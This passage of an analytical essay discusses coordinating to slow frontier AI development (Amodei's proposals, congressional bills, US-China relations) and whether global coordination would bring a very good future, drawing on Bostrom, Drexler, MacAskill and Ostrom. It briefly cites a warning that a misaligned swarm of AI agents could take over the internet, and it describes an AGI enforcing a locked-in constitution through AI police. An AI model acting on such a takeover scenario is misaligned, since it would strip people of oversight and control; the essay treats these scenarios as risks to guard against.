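The hotline could help the United States and China avoid misreading an accident as an attack. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay, where he also asked the United States to hold "the line on export controls". These controls lengthen the American lead, so American companies can slow down for longer without losing it. But they also give China less reason to join an agreement that would leave it permanently behind.

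Amodei's November proposals would give a government much more power than the accord does. Parekh (2026) describes them in detail in the technology newsletter *AI*. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators and assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. A government agency could block releases and training runs. To control the pace, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, because under thresholds a company could continue by making its models safer.

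Amodei also wants a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to build its successors. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. If a company trains a significantly better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps its best model out of capabilities research about 16 per cent of the time, while a 60-day wait does so two-thirds of the time. During the wait, its researchers can still use the previous model. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

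OpenAI's leaders published their own essay later the same day, and Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people but did not say who would enforce them. It also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

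- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models do, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

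The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an enforceable limit on the pace of AI development, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Amodei warned in September that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

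China has also shown more concern. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This suggests Chinese officials may see the race as more like a stag hunt than Americans assume, though neither step commits China to holding back. Before the September steps, Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that China can't accept inspections that open its models and training processes to outsiders, and that the United States had no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Starting with checks on chips and data centres might avoid part of China's objection, but would detect fewer breaches.

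### Objections to an agreement

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, because customers then pay more for less. An agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel, and might even be one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms limit their pace when this is more profitable, whether or not it benefits anyone else. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

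A law setting the limit would largely remove the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. Without such a law, they could keep any agreement narrow. For example, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, ties a pause to a model failing tests for dangerous capabilities, which is easier to defend than a general agreement to release fewer products. Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt the limits individually may also help, though companies that follow a shared plan can still attract suspicion.

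Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he made them. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow do protect it from newcomers. But Amodei wants the new rules to apply only at or near the frontier, and Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that he has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for smaller companies. A limit on capability would also hurt the leader most, since its rivals could catch up. Karpf's suspicion fits export controls and expensive audits better. Legislators could check each rule by asking which companies would lose money under it.

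Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and the 2026 record supports him: companies could drop every limit on pace they adopted that autumn. His article came out before Amodei asked for an agency able to stop a training run. Such an agency would address much of this objection if Congress created it. In the meantime, the voluntary steps may still be useful for testing methods that a law could later require.

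Developers of open-weight models could undo an agreement they haven't joined. If they release a model that exceeds the limit, nobody can recall it. In late 2026 their models were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, so the leading developers could slow down for a while before an open-weight model passed the limit. For a longer slowdown, governments would have to apply the same limit to every developer near the frontier, including those that give their models away. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, China's government would have to take part.

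### How many parties an agreement needs

An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably be enough for a slowdown of about a month. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a slowdown of several months would probably also need Meta and xAI. All five have already signed the White House Accord.

Anything much longer needs both the American and Chinese governments. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and estimates based on open-weight models are shorter. Chatham House finds that AI companies are overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China, which together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. If both governments bound their own developers, the rules would cover nearly everyone who can currently train a frontier model. Keeping track of chips would also require Taiwan's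 help, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones there.

These numbers hold only if frontier training stays expensive and the gap between released models roughly reflects the gap between secret ones. If training became cheap enough for companies outside the United States and China, other countries would have to join the agreement too. Chatham House reports that these countries worry more about getting access to frontier technology than about regulating it strictly, so the United States and China would probably have to offer them access in return for joining.

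## Whether global coordination would bring a very good future

Suppose that everyone able to do serious harm with AI agreed to be careful and kept to the agreement. That would remove one danger, but it would not by itself make the future very good. The achievability claim, that a very good future is within reach with global coordination, rests on four premises:

1. The main obstacles to using technology well are failures to coordinate.
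2. Global coordination would remove those obstacles.
3. A coordinated world would aim at something good.
4. It could correct its mistakes.

If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones above it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent. The claim is easier to defend if "within reach" means only that coordination would make such a future possible than if it means that coordination would probably lead there.

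### What coordination could remove

Bostrom argues in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states might never solve. Without one, rival groups might burn up the resources of space in a rush to claim them, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts, or a single state or person might use a technological lead to take almost everything. Competition might also gradually eliminate what people value, as in "Meditations on Moloch", unless a singleton changed which traits help competitors succeed.

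In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what life would be like if people built superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth it created. Nobody would need to work, because machines would do everything better. People might not even need to exercise or study, since tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept and AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom worries that such lives would lack purpose but is optimistic overall, according to a review by Hammerton (2024). Bostrom thinks great pleasure and beauty might make up for the missing purpose, and that people could set themselves difficult tasks, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we can't judge whether the exchange is worth it.

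Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* begins after people have solved the hardest practical problems. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he names three of them: aligning AI, governing its use, and treating digital minds well if they have moral claims. Only governance is mainly a coordination problem. Alignment is a technical problem, so an agreement can give researchers more time but can't solve it. To treat digital minds well, people must first find out which of them can suffer, and a coordinated world could get this wrong everywhere at once.

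Coordination can also remove one danger while adding to another. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes how a good future could be lost if one actor imposes its goals on everyone, or if competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help competitors. As Carlsmith feared, an authority strong enough to limit competition could itself become a tyrant. A treaty between independent states gives a would-be tyrant less power to seize, but it restrains competition less reliably.

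Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because people have moved from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But the trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. A country that tried to unite the world by force could start the kind of war that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

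Even a utopia would need some coordination to last. If everyone could live in luxury and have as many children as they liked, the population might grow until the luxury ran out. In *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, Smith reports that Bostrom thinks population would need to be controlled across national borders. Smith also quotes a warning that people may have to act before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them".

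### Why greater wealth could help rivals agree

Rivals might coordinate more willingly if they expected to become enormously richer. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler imagines two parties who each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes nine-tenths of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other party ends up with 200 times what it had. Drexler calls outcomes in which all parties gain hugely "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement. He thinks that trying to take everything would be a bad bet, because it adds little to what a party could get by agreement and risks a conflict.

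Suppose two states can divide 10 units of wealth equally or fight over them. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The winner gets 9 units and the loser keeps 1. Each state values wealth by its base-10 logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100, and the loser's 1 unit is worth 0. The table shows what each choice is worth to the stronger state.

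| | Total of 10 | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept half | log 5 = 0.70 | log 50 = 1.70 |
| Fight | 0.8 × log 9 = 0.76 | 0.8 × log 99 = 1.60 |

The stronger state would prefer to fight over 10 units but to share 100. Fighting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 73 per cent when the total is 10 units, or above 85 per cent when it is 100. A larger total favours agreement because the loser still gets only 1 unit and so misses out on much more.

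This result does not hold for some preferences. If the stronger state values every unit equally, fighting over 100 units is worth 79.4 to it on average, and sharing is worth only 50. It would share only if it expected the fighting to destroy more than about 37 per cent of the total. If the state cares only about having more than its rival, growth makes no difference. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world, which only one of them can have, however rich they become.

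The result also depends on what happens to the loser. If the loser kept a tenth of the total instead of a fixed 1 unit, the stronger state would fight over 100 units as readily as over 10. Drexler discusses this feature of logarithms in a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Doubling wealth adds the same value in the formula at any level, but he thinks most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. His argument therefore works best for people who make one large decision before they become rich, because after they have adjusted to their new wealth, they may want to double it again.

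A state might also try to take everything because it fears what its rival could do with half. Drexler answers that purely defensive systems could keep both sides safe even if one were much richer, but he says this needs more investigation. Until someone shows how to build such systems, the promise of wealth gives companies a stronger reason to agree than it gives states that fear conquest.

### Whether a coordinated world would aim at something good

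People could cooperate perfectly and still choose the wrong goals. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they want that doesn't harm others. In this world, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

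Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world might miss most of what people could have achieved. For example, people might own digital beings like software, leaving them far less happy than they could have been. But if digital beings had full voting rights, they might soon outnumber humans and vote away something that matters about human values. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, though they don't say which would be right. They add that the inhabitants might never notice their mistake.

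One serious mistake could prevent a very good future if the value of a future is the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

If each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 3 per cent of a perfect one. Someone who thinks that good things simply add up would reject this model and put the average at 50 per cent.

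Size also matters if every galaxy adds equally to the total value, because even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Many people would say that a happy solar system is already close to the best we could hope for, which implies a ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a ceiling doesn't necessarily make a near-best future easier to reach. If good and bad things each have their own ceiling, a vast civilization could reach the ceiling for bad things by misusing a tiny fraction of its resources. They accept that a single ceiling on the balance of good over bad would avoid this problem, but they find that view less plausible.

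Even if very few possible futures are very good, people might still reach one if they came to agree on what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would agree. People agree on the value of health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. They have also done little moral reflection, so their views have had little chance to diverge. More reflection could increase their disagreement, just as two people who start together may be far apart after each walks 100 miles, though they were still close after 10 metres.

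AI advisers could correct people's factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might not want to act on the advice. Growing rich might not make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, only around 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn.

They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy they can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also create beings that have both. Trade works much less well when two groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods.

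Global coordination could make some of these trades possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which people can spend their resources either on simulations of themselves or on "consensium", something everyone values. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium. But if a million people agree to make consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as they could make alone, so everyone ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards.

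This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players, because anyone who secretly switched back to simulations would gain 1,000 and lose only 1. Enforcement could therefore be extremely valuable. The gain from enforcement disappears if people value consensium less than a millionth as much as simulations of themselves. Nobody knows whether people share a goal like consensium.

Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless someone who does pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the future's value, and they aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats. A majority could also ban something that a minority values greatly. If only a few people hold power, the best moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.

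MacAskill now expects a world that survives to achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent. These figures are judgements about unfamiliar futures, and a low percentage doesn't mean that people's lives would be bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that even our world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best one. Coordination is therefore much more likely to bring a future that its inhabitants would love than one close to the best possible.

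According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than choosing one ideal society and building it. This makes the ability to correct mistakes more important than getting the goal right at the start.

### How a coordinated world could get stuck

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could become a permanent dictatorship. In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), he guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also argues that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes may be helping to bring about something worse.

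Past totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China allowed people relatively normal lives after Mao. A world dictatorship would have no foreign rivals to outperform it, and new technology might keep its leader alive indefinitely.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the government, army and police with copies of himself. A later regime that could design its citizens, human or digital, could design them to approve of it, so it might not need to frighten anyone.

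A well-meaning world could similarly get stuck with its moral errors. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of AI police and soldiers, store copies of it in several places, and use the original to check that later versions kept the same goal. If the constitution reflected the moral errors of its time, nobody might ever be able to remove them. Researchers call this value lock-in, after which the powerful are very unlikely to adopt values from outside a narrow range.

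Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, which would solve many of the problems of detecting and punishing breaches. But the more reliably an AGI enforced the treaty, the harder it would be to change terms that turned out to be wrong. The countries could reduce this danger by giving the treaty an end date or having the AGI enforce a procedure for amending it.

A central authority might also be slow to notice that something is wrong. Caplan claims that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters, though in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously, according to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that contains his chapter. Democracy might not solve this. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that voters would understand a world government even less than they understand national ones. People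 would also have nowhere to emigrate to, as under Bostrom's bad singleton.

Bostrom's partial answer is that a singleton could be a democracy, or a superintelligence that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. It could also maintain many different societies, which would restore some of the benefits of experiment and emigration, but only for as long as the singleton allowed it. Bostrom also suggests that close monitoring could make the world resemble a small village, where everyone knows who cheats. Unlike villagers, though, people who found this oppressive would have nowhere else to go.

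Permanent tyranny is far from inevitable. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Stable totalitarianism*, ranks it somewhat below its most urgent problems because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by seizing control of a great power or a world government, and then make its rule last. This argument is weaker for a world already united under one government, because a tyrant could take over that government instead of conquering other countries. It applies better to a treaty whose members keep their own armies, courts and elections.

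### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who coordinated without a single authority in charge. She called such arrangements polycentric, meaning that they have many partly independent decision-making centres, which can learn from and check each other.

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom examined communities that had shared a resource for generations without ruining it. The Swiss village of Törbel decided in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to check. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot every day. Anyone who took another boat's good spot would meet its crew,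 who had good reason to complain.

Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, users helped make the rules and monitored each other, penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and people had cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside governments respected the users' right to organise. Larger systems worked in layers, with local groups inside regional ones. She and her colleagues later compared well over a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers usually got more water to the most distant fields than those run by government agencies, although the agencies often had better canals.

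These communities show that people can escape a prisoner's dilemma without handing power to a central ruler. But Ostrom also described failures, including continued overfishing at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. The successful groups in her book had between 50 and 15,000 members, who lived in the same country, depended on the resource and could watch each other. The developers of a dangerous AI might be strangers on different continents. They might also be unable to correct a mistake, whereas a village that set its quota too high could lower it the next year.

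Ostrom's work therefore supports a small set of global rules. Every country has to meet a common minimum standard on weakest-link problems, such as keeping dangerous pathogens contained. But countries can make different choices about schools, taxes, medicine and most uses of AI, and copy whatever works. A singleton that allowed diversity might look much the same from day to day, but in a polycentric world no central authority could abolish that diversity, because the separate communities would keep enough power to resist. That power would also make it harder to stop a community from breaking the common rules.

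### The cost of waiting too long

A world coordinated enough to stop dangerous AI could also stop all AI development. If it never built superintelligence, it might miss the future that Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*. It would also lose a possible defence against other existential threats, since Bostrom points out that AI that went well could protect people from many of them. A permanent ban could therefore be a catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably under it.

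A temporary pause costs much less. Suppose that superintelligence would cause a disaster with probability *r* if people deployed it today, that safety research lowers this risk by a fraction *d* each year, and that other causes might wipe out humanity with probability *b* each year. To have the best chance of a good outcome, people should wait another year if

*r* > *b*/(*b* + *d* − *bd*)

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses a *d* of 10 per cent and a *b* of 0.1 per cent, which means waiting until the risk falls to about 1 per cent. The table shows what happens if the risk starts at 20 per cent and research makes faster or slower progress.

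| Yearly fall in risk | Deploy when the risk is about | Length of pause | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 29 years | 96% |
| 5% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |

Immediate deployment has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, so a long pause is well worth it if research quickly reduces the risk. Waiting achieves nothing if the risk doesn't fall at all, so a pause that also stopped people from learning how to make AI safe would defeat its purpose.

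The best time to deploy superintelligence depends on whose interests count. Slightly under 1 per cent of the world's people die each year, and superintelligence might save many of them. Someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore set *b* at about 1 per cent. With a *d* of 10 per cent, they would deploy after 8 years, at a risk of about 9 per cent. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait the full 29 years. An elderly leader with a higher risk of dying might not want to wait even 8 years, so a coordinated world could still take too much risk if a few such people made the decision.

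All this assumes that the pause ends at the right time. An authority set up to enforce it might exaggerate the remaining danger to keep its powers, or people might keep raising the standard of proof because nobody wants to be responsible for a disaster. A fixed end date would guard against both, but rivals could prepare for it and might start racing again as soon as it arrived. The parties could instead agree at the start on what evidence of safety would end the pause, and require a new vote to continue it if that evidence had not appeared after a set number of years.
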